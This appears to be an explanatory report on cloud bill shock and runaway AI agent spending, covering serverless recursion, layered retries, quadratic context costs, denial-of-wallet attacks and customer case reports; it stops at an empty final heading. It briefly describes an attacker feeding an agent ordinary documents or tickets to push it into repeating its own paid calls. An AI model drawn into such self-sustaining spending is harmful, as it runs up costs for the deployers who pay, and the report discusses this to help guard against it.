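# Cloud bill shock and runaway AI agents: what past cost explosions show about agents that spend money

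## How metered services and AI agents run up a bill

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network, in amounts the customer can change at any moment. Mell and Grance (2011) give the usual definition in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list "measured service" as an essential characteristic, meaning that the provider meters what each customer uses and typically charges by use. They also note that the available capacity will "often appear to be unlimited" to the customer.

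Metered services charge per request, second, gigabyte or token (the unit of text by which providers meter language models), so customers learn the total only afterwards. Metered billing makes small projects very cheap to run, but it also lets a program spend money without anyone approving the purchase. Some cloud customers have received bills far above what they expected, which the industry calls bill shock. AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop and call tools, now use services billed in the same way. How much we can learn about agents from past cloud bills depends on how similarly the two run up costs.

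### The price of a thumbnail

Suppose a website needs a small version of every picture its users upload. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses this example in its beginners' *Tutorial* on thumbnail images. The developer creates two "buckets", which are storage areas in AWS's S3 service, and a short program called CreateThumbnail. When a picture arrives in the first bucket, S3 sends an event, a small message naming the bucket and the file. The event makes AWS run the program, which fetches the picture, shrinks it and saves the result in the second bucket.

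CreateThumbnail is a serverless function, which is code that the cloud provider runs on demand on servers the customer doesn't manage, starting as many copies as incoming events require. An upload to S3 is the event trigger that starts the function automatically, and S3 does not wait for it to finish.

AWS charges $0.20 per million requests for Lambda, its serverless function service, plus $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second, which is one gigabyte of memory in use for one second. The tutorial gives the function one gigabyte. Assuming each picture takes a second, one thumbnail costs about $0.000017 and a million cost $16.87, excluding storage charges and a monthly free allowance. A single run is too cheap to worry about, but the bill can grow large if the function runs far more often than intended.

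Three features of the service affect the count. One is autoscaling, which automatically adds machines or function copies as load rises. Lambda needs a separate copy for every request in progress, so if 300 pictures arrive each second and each takes one second to process, it needs 300 copies. AWS (2023) announced that each function can add 1,000 copies every ten seconds, up to the account's limit.

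That limit is a quota, a cap on how much of a resource can be in use or requested. According to AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*, the default is 1,000 copies at once across all of an account's functions in one region. A thumbnail function running continuously at that quota costs about $61 an hour, or nearly $1,460 a day. Even when the quota works as designed, it limits only the rate of spending, not the total.

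Retries can also add to the bill. AWS's *How Lambda handles errors and retries with asynchronous invocation* explains that, by default, Lambda runs a function two more times after an error. If a damaged file makes the function hang until the tutorial's ten-second timeout, the three failed runs cost about thirty times as much as making one thumbnail successfully. Events that arrive when the quota is full go back into a queue, and Lambda keeps trying them for up to six hours, so a full quota may only postpone the work and its cost. Retries are sensible when faults are brief, but when many clients repeat failed requests to an overloaded service, they can sustain the overload, which engineers call a retry storm.

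Suppose the developer mistakenly saves the thumbnails in the first bucket. Each thumbnail then counts as an upload and runs the function again, which makes another thumbnail. AWS's *Process Amazon S3 event notifications with Lambda* warns about this error. Using the second bucket avoids it. A reader of the developer's code would not see the loop, because it passes through the storage service. AWS notes in a blog post on the problem that infinite loops are not new to programmers, but they can consume more resources in a service that scales. AWS now stops some of these loops by default, including loops through S3.

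### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it calls tools and uses the results to choose its next action. Suppose a user asks an agent for the opening hours of twenty museums. The agent program sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a call to a search tool. The program runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either calls the search tool again or gives its answer. In the simplest design, the loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

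Each turn can add several charges:

- Input tokens, for everything the program sends to the model. This includes the conversation so far, so the charge tends to rise from turn to turn.
- Output tokens, for what the model writes. For reasoning models, as Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, points out, providers also charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual limit on output length does not bound.
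- The tool's own fee, if the search service or database charges per call. The "tool" may also be a second agent, with a loop and charges of its own.
- Any machines the agent starts. AWS prices its MicroVMs, a kind of small virtual machine, per second for each instance. A rented machine can go on costing money after the agent has finished its task.

A paid tool is any service an agent can call that adds to a bill, including the model itself. Whoever deployed the agent pays the charges, not the makers of the software framework it runs on. The user who typed the request pays only if the deployer passes the cost on.

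As with the thumbnail function, the result of one paid step in an agent can set off the next. The developer's configuration fixes the path of the misplaced thumbnails, so every round does the same thing, but in an agent the model's output helps decide whether there is a next round and what it buys. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not count a loop as bounded just because it ends when the model stops asking for tools, since that exit depends on what the model writes. Agent frameworks therefore offer a step limit, which is a maximum number of turns, iterations or calls in one run. Developers sometimes leave it out or attach it to the wrong part of the program.

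### Alerts, quotas and caps

People who say they have "set a budget" may have set up an alert, a quota or a spend cap. A budget alert sends a message when recorded spending passes a threshold, but doesn't stop anything by itself. A quota limits how much of a resource can be used. A spend cap blocks further use once spending reaches a set amount. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, anyone creating a budget must choose either "Alerts only" or "Spend cap enforcement".

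These controls would affect the thumbnail function differently. Suppose its owner wants to pay no more than $50 a month. A budget alert at $50 sends the owner an email, but the function keeps running. With a quota of ten copies, a function that runs constantly at that limit costs about $437 in thirty days. A $50 spend cap blocks further runs, including those that make thumbnails for waiting users. AWS has a spend limit, so far available only to some customers, that pauses the entire project when usage reaches it. A bill can still exceed a cap on Google Cloud, which does not enforce its caps instantly and charges the customer for the excess.

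A step limit is the nearest thing to a quota for agents. It caps the number of turns, but twenty turns may cost a few cents or a great deal, depending on what the agent does. A pre-call check limits spending instead. Before each paid call, the program estimates the cost and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. This can stop a call before anyone owes money for it, provided the estimate is not too low.

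### What counts as a runaway

A runaway is spending that continues without any further human decision until something outside the process stops it. Most overspending instead comes from a series of human decisions, as when a company's staff use a paid model twice as much as planned.

It seems best to keep the word "runaway" for a process that keeps generating new charges of its own. A forgotten machine is a harder case, because its cost also continues with no new decision. But its bill is just an hourly price multiplied by the hours, which the owner could have worked out on the first day. The Good Tech Things newsletter article *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer* makes the same distinction between a forgotten machine, which costs a steady few dollars an hour, and functions that trigger themselves.

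Denial of wallet is an attack that aims to run up the victim's bill instead of taking the service down. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines it as the intentional, mass and continual invocation of serverless functions to the point of financial exhaustion. In one method it describes, which would work very well against the thumbnail site, the attacker creates fake users and has each upload the largest profile picture the site will accept. The site stays up throughout, and *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) treats financial damage "without disrupting availability" as the attack's defining feature.

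A flood of fake users differs from a runaway because an outsider has to keep sending requests, and the charges end when the requests do. But an attacker can also start a runaway. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who sends an agent only ordinary inputs, such as a document or a support ticket, to push it into repeating its own calls. The agent then keeps the spending going by itself. Kelly and colleagues warn that timeouts and request limits, used to defend against denial of wallet, can turn the attack back into denial of service because genuine users run into the same limits.

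Four conditions look likely to matter when a small mistake becomes a large bill:

1. A process feeds itself. The thumbnail triggers the function that made it, or the tool's error message sends the agent back for another try.
2. No effective ceiling applies. There may well be a limit somewhere, on the wrong quantity or in the wrong place. A cap on turns inside one agent does little if an outer program keeps starting that agent afresh.
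3. The signal comes late. Billing delay is the time between using a service and its cost appearing in billing data. At Google Cloud it is typically less than a day but can exceed 24 hours. Other warnings can lag as well: as AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* notes, the email about a loop that the company has already stopped may take up to 3.5 hours.
4. Nobody is placed to stop it. The owner is asleep, or the person who sees the alert has no authority to shut the service down. Background work makes this more likely, since no user sits waiting for a reply and wondering what has happened.

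These conditions are a hypothesis that the cases could count against. A huge bill that grew while someone with a working off switch was watching would suggest that the fourth condition matters less than it seems. The list deliberately omits autoscaling. Good Tech Things argues that a self-triggering function that moves expensive data could cost five figures overnight while running one copy at a time. If that estimate is right, autoscaling makes a runaway bill grow faster but isn't necessary for one.

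### What the evidence can show

Calculations from list prices and limits, like the rough sums above, show how large a bill a service permits, but not that anyone has ever received one that large. Case reports from customers can document real bills, often with a cause, but people write about the bills that shocked them, so the reports are a poor guide to how often this happens or what a typical case costs. Reports of agent incidents have the same weakness. The reviews that companies publish after outages explain mechanisms much better because they usually rely on internal logs. They tend to measure lost service rather than money, so they are more useful for understanding retry storms than bills.

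Catalogs put many incidents side by side. Khan, who compiled one from public bug reports about agent software, claims that the failures recur but expressly makes no claim about how common they are. He searched for failures, so the share he found is weak evidence about agents in general. A code scan like the one Hou and colleagues ran starts from programs instead of complaints, and can find a costly loop with no bound before it has harmed anyone. It can't show whether that loop ever ran away in use, and it misses agents that merely get nowhere when nothing in the source code reveals the problem. Company surveys reach firms that never file a public report, but they rely on whoever chose to answer and what they remember.

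Experiments are the best way to find out whether a limit makes a difference, because the researcher can run the same task with and without it. But the tasks are usually small, and the researcher picks them. Providers' documentation is reliable on what their controls cover and leave out, but only a real case can show whether a control has ever cut short a runaway.

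## How fast runaway spending grows: recursion, retries, growing context and delay

We can work out how fast a runaway could spend from list prices and limits. The calculations below use the thumbnail function, which costs about $0.000017 for a one-second run, and a language model with an example price of $3 per million input tokens.

### Runs that trigger more runs

If each run of a function triggers b more, the nth generation after the first run has bⁿ runs. With b = 2, the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, slightly more than AWS's default quota of 1,000 simultaneous runs. At one second per run, the function reaches that quota in about ten seconds and has cost three and a half cents. The number of simultaneous runs then stops growing, and the cost rises at a steady rate of about $61 an hour until something stops the function.

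So the explosive phase adds almost nothing to the bill, which depends on the quota and on how long the function runs at it. With b = 10, the function would reach the quota in three generations instead of ten, but the bill would change by only a few cents. With a quota of 10,000 copies, growth would last only three or four more generations, but the bill would then rise by about $607 an hour.

Each misplaced thumbnail triggers one further run, so b = 1. A single chain of thumbnails costs about $1.46 a day, which is easy to miss. But every upload starts another chain, and none of them ends, so a site that receives 100 pictures a day would fill the quota in ten days. If b averages less than 1, each chain ends after 1/(1 − b) runs on average, so at b = 0.9 the mistake multiplies the normal cost by ten.

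The queue that builds up once the quota is full can also become expensive. With b = 2, a thousand runs finish each second and produce two thousand events, half of which have to wait. If the service keeps them all, the queue holds 3.6 million events after an hour. If the developer then fixes the code but doesn't clear the queue, the function will run at the quota for another hour to work through it, which costs another $61.

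A function can start thousands of copies of itself even if those copies don't start any more. Pudwell's *The curious case of the spiralling AWS Lambda bill* describes a customer's function that ran once an hour to delete empty log files. It called itself once for each group of logs in the account, and the number of groups rose month by month until the function was running about 15,000 times an hour, at a cost of over $900 a month. Half of the runs finished within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than ten minutes because so many copies had exceeded another AWS service's rate limit and kept retrying. The runs added up to 176 hours of execution in every hour, which means that an average of 176 copies were running at once, too few for the default concurrency quota to have held the cost down.

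### Retries in several layers

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large services running), gives the standard calculation of how retries multiply. A web page calls a frontend server, which calls a backend, which calls a database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three layers above it makes up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. In general, k layers that each make up to r attempts can turn one request into rᵏ, so a fourth layer would raise the maximum to 256.

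Three nested layers of retries, each allowing four attempts, can make up to 64 attempts in total, but they come close to that only when nearly every attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the expected number of attempts is (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p). That is 2 when half of all attempts fail, 10 when 90% fail and 47 when 99% fail. A developer who tests the system with occasional faults will therefore see a few useful retries and no sign that the layers multiply.

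Agent software can have the same layers. A scheduler restarts a failed job, the agent repeats a failed step, and the tool repeats its own call to a model. If that call sends 50,000 tokens, one attempt costs $0.15 and 64 attempts cost $9.60. Whether the deployer owes all of this depends on where the failure occurs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not bill for a web search that fails with an error, according to its *Pricing* page. But if the model has answered and the program rejects the answer as malformed, the deployer still pays for the tokens.

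Unlike recursion, retries across layers end on their own because each layer stops after its last attempt. They multiply the cost of a runaway but don't create one unless something resubmits the request, as an agent may do after reading the error message.

Google advises engineers to limit the retries for each request and to avoid retrying at several levels. It also suggests a retry budget for a whole server process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which requests fail. This holds retries to a fixed rate instead of letting them multiply. However, engineers choose that rate to protect a server, and it may be far too high to control spending. At $0.15 each, 60 retries a minute cost $540 an hour.

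### Agents that resend their history

Suppose an agent's task starts with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Because the program resends the whole conversation every time, it is sending 408,000 tokens at once by step 200. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, gives the total for n steps, with a start of s tokens and growth of p tokens per step:

total input = n·s + p·n(n − 1)/2

For 200 steps, this comes to 2 million + 39.8 million = 41.8 million tokens, or about $125. Without growth, the same steps would use 2 million tokens and cost $6. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long costs nearly four times as much.

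| Steps | No growth | Growing history | Growing history, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.50 | $8.85 | $1.26 |
| 100 | $3.00 | $32.70 | $3.99 |
| 200 | $6.00 | $125.40 | $13.95 |
| 400 | $12.00 | $490.80 | $51.87 |

The last column allows for prompt caching, in which the provider keeps its processing of the earlier conversation and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store tokens for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the input price to read them back. OpenAI uses the same ratios for its GPT-6 models. In the 200-step run, the program stores 408,000 tokens once each and rereads 41.4 million. Caching cuts the bill by almost 90%, but the cost still grows nearly with the square of the run's length. On its newest models, Anthropic charges as little as a fortieth of the input price to read tokens back, which would bring the cost of the 200-step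 run to about $4.60.

An agent gets the caching discount only if it makes its next request within five minutes. One that checks on something every ten minutes would have to store its entire history again each time, and 200 steps would cost $157, more than with no caching at all. Storing tokens for an hour, at twice the input price, avoids this for about a dollar extra.

Price changes for long prompts can make the curve steeper. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI doubles the input price at 272,000 tokens, which the example run passes after about 130 steps. On most of its current models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to a million tokens, which is the most these models can take in at once. The example run would reach that limit after 495 steps. The program must then stop or discard some of the history, so here too the limit eventually turns the curve into a straight line.

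exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, from a company that makes a coding agent, refines the formula. The cost of rereading is really the number of tokens times the number of calls, and it resembles a square only because the two usually grow together. An agent that reads a large file in one call therefore pays less than one that reads it in five pieces. In one ordinary programming session that cost $12.93, cache reads made up 87% of the total by the end.

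Cache reads made up almost the same share of the bill in a much larger record. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, counted the tokens that one developer's coding agent used in 28 days. The agent sent 15.3 billion input tokens, of which 99.3% came from the cache. Caching cut the bill at list prices from $77,059 to $8,785, and cache reads made up 87% of the reduced bill. The share was lower in *Harness or Model?* (2026), at 58% for one agent using Claude Opus 4.8 and about half for agents using GPT-5.5. That study's cost ledger at first overstated some costs by up to 7.7 times, mainly because it counted cached tokens twice. A pre-call check with the same error would stop an agent that had spent only a fraction of its budget.

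The example's cost of $125 is far above the typical cost in one set of agent runs, but not extreme for a heavy user. Besanson replayed the logs of 3,000 runs in which an agent tried to fix reported software bugs. Total input curved upwards in every run, as it must when a program resends a growing history, and the typical curve was about 60% steeper than his formula predicts from the run's growth per turn. Even so, the median growth was only about 270 tokens a turn, compared with 2,000 a step in the example, and the median run lasted 61 turns. At the median prompt of 21,600 tokens, 61 turns would cost about $4 without caching. But the developer whom Peng and colleagues followed sent an average of 480,000 tokens per request, more than the example reaches at its last step.

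*Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that keeping the history below a fixed size makes total token use rise only in proportion to the number of steps. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the 200-step run would use at most 10 million tokens and cost at most $30 before caching. But the agent may lose information it needs. When Besanson simulated a limit of half the median prompt, it saved 56% of the tokens but removed some of the history in every run. A limit of twice the median saved only 2% and still removed history in 23% of the runs.

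### The price of a late response

Once spending has settled at a steady rate, the loss depends on how long it lasts:

overspend = burn rate × (time to signal + time to react + time to stop)

The burn rate is the unwanted spending per hour. The time to signal runs from the start of the problem to the first warning, the time to react runs from that warning to someone's decision to act, and the time to stop runs from that decision to the last charge. Suppose the thumbnail function costs $61 an hour when running at its quota, the billing data arrives after 12 hours, the owner sleeps for another eight, and finding the right switch takes 15 minutes. The overspend is about $1,230, with $729 spent before the billing data arrives, $486 while the owner sleeps and $15 during the search for the switch.

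Controls work on different parts of this formula:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Budget alert | Shortens the time to signal, but not below the billing delay |
| Alarm on the number of runs | Shortens the time to signal without waiting for billing data |
| Person on call | Shortens the time to react |
| Automatic shutdown after an alert | Removes most of the time to react |
| Tested off switch that also empties the queue | Shortens the time to stop |
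| Quota | Lowers the burn rate |
| Spend cap | Removes the time to react, but still depends on how soon the provider registers the spending |
| Step limit or pre-call check | Acts inside the program before the next call, so there is no delay to shorten |

Google's guidance on resilient systems likewise recommends automating as many protective measures as is safe, to reduce reaction time. For the function above, a person on call who responded in ten minutes would save about $476. Automation would save only $10 more, so most of the savings come from having someone on call.

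The formula understates the loss if spending is still accelerating. If the agent with the growing history above takes one step a minute without caching, it spends $33 in its first hundred minutes and $93 in the next hundred. A delay late in a long run therefore costs more than the same delay near the start.

A single agent spends money more slowly than a function running at its quota. The developer in Peng and colleagues' study spent about $13 an hour on average, counting nights and weekends, so a day's delay would cost a little over $300. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson works through a 100-turn run on Claude Opus 5 that spends $16.31 on cache reads over about 3.3 hours, or roughly $5 an hour. The danger is greater when agents can start other agents. A thousand runs like Alderson's at once would spend nearly $5,000 an hour on cache reads alone, about 80 times as much as a thousand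 copies of the thumbnail function. Providers limit how many requests and tokens each organisation can use per minute, which might keep spending below that level.

### Models of denial of wallet

The most detailed calculations of this kind concern deliberate attacks. Kelly and colleagues could not responsibly attack a commercial cloud, so they built a small one from four desktop computers. One ran an open-source serverless platform and a program that calculated what its activity would cost on AWS, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The other three attacked it. A single attacking machine, using a well-known tool for flooding websites, triggered over 130,000 function runs in an hour. The researchers could contain the damage by limiting the number of requests from one address. They concluded that a serious attacker would use many machines, each sending requests slowly enough to pass for a genuine user.

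They based the damage estimate on a function that shrinks a phone photo. In their tests on AWS, it ran for 2.95 seconds with half a gigabyte of memory. They then assumed a network of 1,000 hijacked machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, and estimated that the victim would owe roughly $40,000 after a month and $400,000 to $500,000 after a year. The monthly figure is consistent with AWS's list price, at which 1.44 billion runs in thirty days cost about $36,000 before request charges. At that price, the one-hour flood from a single machine would have cost about $3 if it had hit this function.

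However, the estimate leaves out AWS's default limit of 1,000 copies of a function running at once. Two million requests an hour, at 2.95 seconds each, would require about 1,640. Under the limit, the function could cost at most about $22,000 in thirty days, and AWS would reject the remaining requests, including some from real users. The limit matters even more in the researchers' larger example, in which 10,000 machines do a year's damage in one month. Function charges would still be at most about $22,000 a month, but hardly any real users would get through.

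Kelly and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by uploading very large pictures. Their AWS function took about 41 times as long to process the largest picture as the smallest, so an attacker gains as much from one request with the largest as from about 41 with the smallest. A maximum picture size would prevent this, but a limit on the number of requests would not.

*A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* covers later research, which distinguishes sudden floods from slow, inconspicuous traffic and from attacks on chains of functions, where one request sets off several services. The review describes the growth in a chained attack as exponential, which is true only if the functions keep triggering several others. In a plain chain of five functions, each request causes only five runs. The review mentions simulations in which calls every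 few seconds for a month cost the victim hundreds or thousands of dollars. At the price of Kelly and colleagues' photo function, a call every three seconds would cost about $21 a month, so losses that large require a much more expensive function or many callers.

Other researchers have tried to shorten the time to signal. One detector in the review, Gringotts, monitors each function's use of processor time and memory and raises the alarm after 1.86 seconds on average, or about three cents of spending at $61 an hour. But Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote in 2021, and four years later the review still lists the lack of real data as a major obstacle. Researchers train detectors largely on simulated traffic, where attacks may be easier to distinguish from legitimate use than they are in real traffic. The review's survey of Australian security professionals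 found that only 13.6% had heard of denial of wallet, and none could confirm that their organisation had been a victim. That may mean that attacks are rare or that nobody is looking for them.

Finding out how often functions trigger themselves or retries pile up requires looking at real traffic, and a test can easily miss the problem. Besanson ran a circuit breaker, which stops a sequence of calls that goes on too long, over 50,000 requests from a record of Azure OpenAI traffic. It never tripped, and he concluded that the record contained no retry storms. But he had removed failed responses, which set off retries, from the data. He had also divided the traffic into sequences of at most ten requests and set the breaker at one and a half times that length, so it could not have tripped. On the logs of coding agents, a breaker set at one and a half times the median length tripped in 11.4% of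 runs, but many of those agents may have been working on hard problems.

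## Case reports from cloud customers: self-triggering functions and scaling without a ceiling

Some cloud customers have described publicly how a loop or a rush of visitors ran up their bills. Their accounts show how such mistakes get into a program and why they can go unnoticed for days or weeks.

### A scraper that called itself

The most detailed account is *How we accidentally burned $72,000 in two hours*, in which the founder of Milkie Way, a small startup, describes a test in March 2020. The company was about to launch a service for public announcements and wanted some content before the first users arrived, so the team wrote a scraper, a program that collects content from web pages. They first ran it on Google's serverless functions, which cut off each run after about nine minutes. Then they moved it to Cloud Run, a Google service that starts copies of a customer's program on demand.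 They stored the results in a database from Firebase, Google's set of tools for app developers.

To get around the time limit, the founder sketched a design in which each copy would read only one page. For each link on the page, it would send Cloud Run a new request, which would start more copies. The program had no stopping condition and didn't check whether it had already read a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running forever. The number of requests grew exponentially until Cloud Run reached its default maximum of 1,000 copies, each able to handle 80 requests at once.

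As a precaution, the founder had created a separate project for the test, given it a $7 budget and put Firebase on its free plan, which has a daily limit. At worst, he expected the test to use up the day's allowance. But he had attached a payment card to the project to use Cloud Run, and Google automatically moved Firebase to its paid plan, which had no daily limit. The $7 budget didn't cap spending either, because it was only an alert.

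The team sent a few requests by hand and left the program running. When its log messages stopped, they thought it had ended, but it was still running in the background. Late the next day, the founder found three emails that Google had sent a few minutes apart, telling him about the Firebase upgrade, that he had exceeded his budget and that his card had failed. The billing page showed about $5,000. The total rose to $15,000 within five minutes and $25,000 within twenty, and after two hours it stopped at just under $72,000.

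Those two hours are probably how long the billing page took to catch up, not how long the program spent money. The founder says Google's billing data was about a day behind. The copies ran for a total of 16,022 hours in 24 hours, an average of 668 at once. By the time he saw the first $5,000, he probably already owed most of the other $67,000. When the invoice arrived, Firebase's own usage page still showed only 42,000 reads and writes for the month, although the program had made 116 billion reads.

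At six cents per 100,000, those reads cost $69,600, or 97% of the bill. The database handled about a billion reads a minute at its peak, which cost $36,000 an hour. That is almost 600 times what the thumbnail function would cost with the same number of copies. A limit on copies is therefore a poor guide to the bill if each copy can run up unlimited charges on another service.

The founder doesn't explain why the program made about 3,500 reads for every write. If each run reread what earlier runs had stored, the cost per run would have risen as the database grew, much as the cost per step rises for an agent that resends its history at each step.

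He estimates that the test would have been 500 times cheaper with a maximum of two copies. It would still have cost $144, about twenty times the budget, but a small company could have paid that.

The founder's card had a limit of $100. When the payment failed, Google suspended every project that used the card, three days before the planned launch. He spent the weekend contacting lawyers and reading about bankruptcy, then sent Google a long report on the incident. Google took about ten days to respond and eventually waived the bill. He had worked at Google for six and a half years but says he didn't use any personal contacts.

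Google has since changed Cloud Run's default maximum, though not necessarily because of this case. Someone replying to a customer called dm89f11 on Google's community forum said the default was 100 copies. According to Google Cloud's *About maximum instances*, the default now depends on the customer's quotas in each region, and a quota of 1,000 processors can still allow 1,000 copies.

Automatic upgrades have also continued to cause trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a 2026 case in which an attacker found the public address of an app that Jesse Davies had published months earlier. By the time Davies received a budget alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Tech and Business reports that during the attack, Google automatically moved his account from a tier with a $2,000 limit to one with a limit of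 at least $20,000. Davies later found nine safety features that he thought should have prevented the charges, but all were off by default.

### Loops that ran unnoticed

A slower loop can also become expensive if its owner has learned to ignore the warnings. DataChef's *How We Paid 14,000$ Bill to AWS and Why We Liked It!* describes the company's test of a system on EventBridge, an AWS service that passes events between programs. AWS ran the system's functions whenever an event matched a certain rule. By mistake, the functions then published events that matched the same rule and set them off again. The system still produced the right results, so nothing looked wrong from the outside.

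The loop began in mid-June 2021. DataChef's only budget alert was for spending over $10 a month. Ordinary use often reached that amount, so the staff assumed the alert was harmless. Because it covered a whole month, they got no further warning when costs jumped. On 1 July the new month's alert arrived with a forecast of $23,000, and the engineer started looking for the cause.

DataChef was lucky that the month ended when it did. The loop cost roughly $875 a day, so if it had begun on the second of the month, it could have run up about $25,000 in charges before the next alert.

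Finding the loop also took some investigation. The billing charts showed a jump in the cost of Step Functions, an AWS service that runs jobs with several steps, but nobody had labelled these jobs with an owner or a project. The engineer looked for functions with an unusual number of runs, stopped the likely cause and recreated the loop to check. DataChef now labels what it runs and has a daily budget alert as well as a monthly forecast. If a daily alert had been in place in June and someone had read it, the loss might have been $1,000 or $2,000.

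*Catching and Preventing AWS Lambda Looping*, published by the FinOps Foundation, describes a loop that cost over $10,000 in one long weekend. The Foundation is an industry body for people who manage cloud spending. In its example, a development team wrote a function that checked for a certain event and then imported data, analysed it and produced reports. The team deployed it on the Friday before a three-day weekend. The event persisted, so the function kept repeating the whole job.

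Nobody received a warning, and the company's cost team noticed the jump only by chance after the holiday, while looking at general spending. The function's charges had never exceeded $500 a month, but that figure isn't quite comparable with the $10,000, which also includes an analytics service the function used. The team then set up an alert for any hour in which the function's or the analytics service's charges differed from their usual level by more than 20%. On another holiday weekend, the alert would help only if someone was on call to read it.

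Pudwell's customer was losing $900 a month to a log-cleaning function that called itself. At that rate, it would have taken about eleven months to lose what the FinOps Foundation's team lost in a weekend. The function was meant to save money on storage. It ran in an account for developers, whose release process kept creating new log groups, which drove up the cost. The customer had no budget alerts and discovered the problem only after hiring consultants to reduce its AWS bill.

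The consultants deleted the empty log groups and added another function to keep deleting them. They also set alerts at five levels, from 90% to 200% of expected spending, and turned on AWS's detector for unusual costs, though Pudwell points out that it may miss a cost that rises gradually. The consultants asked AWS to lower the account's limit of 1,000 function copies running at once, but AWS said it didn't support this. A lower limit would have saved much money only if it had been well below the function's average of 176 copies.

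In July 2023 AWS introduced loop detection, which stops some functions after about 16 rounds, but it might not have stopped any of these three loops. Dunenfeld, who writes for the cost-monitoring company Vantage, notes that it works only for loops through certain services, and her list doesn't include EventBridge, which carried DataChef's loop. The copies of the log-cleaning function didn't start more copies, so there was no long chain for AWS to detect. The FinOps Foundation's account recommends loop detection, but if its function found the same old event each time it ran, there may have been no chain there either.

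Dunenfeld also describes smaller cases in which retries made a function run repeatedly. One developer's function contained a retry that made every run start another, and a single call cost hundreds of dollars. In another case, the messaging service Telegram sent a request to a function through an AWS gateway that timed out after 30 seconds. When the function took longer, the gateway returned an error and Telegram sent the request again. The function sometimes finished in time, which ended the loop but made the fault harder to find.

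### Bills from real visitors

A website can run up a huge bill without any bug. In 2024 a customer of Netlify, a web hosting company, received an email about an overdue bill of $104,500. The site was a simple static one, meaning it sent every visitor the same files, and it was on Netlify's free Starter plan. In a post quoted in Anglepoised Notes' *Bye, bye, Netlify*, the customer reported 190 terabytes of traffic in four days. The plan included 100 gigabytes a month, which the site was using up every three minutes, and each further 100 gigabytes cost about $55.

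Netlify's support staff at first suspected an attack. According to Cybernews, they offered to reduce the bill to 20%, and then to 5%, or $5,225. The customer posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News instead of paying. In a reply quoted in the forum thread *Netlify billing horror story*, Netlify's chief executive said the company would not charge the customer. Netlify later decided that the traffic had not been an attack.

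Netlify deliberately left out a ceiling. Its chief executive said the company preferred to keep free sites online during a surge and forgive the bill later, because it could never make up for it "if we ruin your moment of glory". Many customers would have preferred their sites to go offline. In the forum thread *Add automated kill switch or rate limiting to prevent excess billing*, knapsack8008 said they would have been perfectly happy for a site to go down after 100 gigabytes. A Netlify staff member replied that customers could not yet set a limit, and that the support team would review all large bills before sending them. Another forum member thought it unfair to expect paying customers to cover the costs of those who wanted to pay nothing.

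Netlify has since introduced a plan that never charges for extra use but suspends a site at its monthly limit (*Introducing Our FREE Plan!*). Customers can still choose the Starter plan, which bills for extra traffic. When a customer asked about the change (scottrlarson, in *Free Plan Automigration Email*), staff explained that Starter accounts now needed a payment method and that Netlify would move those without one to the Free plan. Suspension would also stop email for customers who use Netlify to direct it, so staff advised anyone running something important to stay on the Starter plan.

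Cara, a portfolio app for artists, received a similar bill from the hosting company Vercel in June 2024. Its founder, the photographer Jingna Zhang, had promised not to train AI on users' work, and artists rushed to join after learning that Meta was training AI on Instagram posts. Dataconomy's *What is Cara app and how to use it* (2024) reports that Cara grew from 40,000 to 650,000 users in a week. The Code Report's *When your serverless computing bill goes parabolic* (2024) says its bill for serverless functions had reached $96,000 by 7 June and was still growing. Fast Company's *This app went viral. Now it's struggling with success* (2024) cites a later post in which Zhang said hosting cost $100,000 for the week, up from $2,000 a month.

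Growth in users explains only part of the increase. Cara's hosting cost a little over one cent per user per week before the surge and about 15 cents in the week of the surge. Zhang later expected to pay $660,000 a year for about a million users, which is again a little over one cent per user per week. New users may have been unusually active, or many visitors may have looked around without joining. But Zhang was also planning to make the code cheaper to run, and she had complained during the surge that the bill didn't match her request logs. So inefficient code may have greatly increased that week's bill.

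Cara's team may have had plenty of warning. In *Four Ways to Reduce Your Vercel Serverless Costs*, Oz mentions a customer that grew to 500,000 users almost overnight without setting a spend limit, and ignored twelve emails from Vercel and a personal message from a Vercel employee. Oz doesn't name the customer, but the description fits Cara. His company sells tools for lowering Vercel bills, so he has a reason to stress that high bills are avoidable. Even a team that read every email might have hesitated to take the app offline in a week when hundreds of thousands of artists were trying to join.

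Vercel already offered spending controls at the time of the Netlify bill a few months earlier. Vercel's *Spend Management now enabled by default on Pro* (2025) announced that teams on its Pro plan would automatically get a budget and email alerts, with the default budget for new teams set at $200. But sites keep running after they reach the budget unless the customer has turned on a hard limit. If Oz's unnamed customer was Cara, more emails seem unlikely to have helped.

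The hard limit has gaps too. Vercel's *Spend Management* warns that the company checks spending only every few minutes, so a site can exceed its limit before it stops. On the Pro plan, the limit also excludes AI Gateway, Vercel's service for calling AI models, which has separate budgets. A customer could therefore set a $200 limit and still owe thousands for a runaway agent that calls models through the gateway.

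### Paying for refused requests

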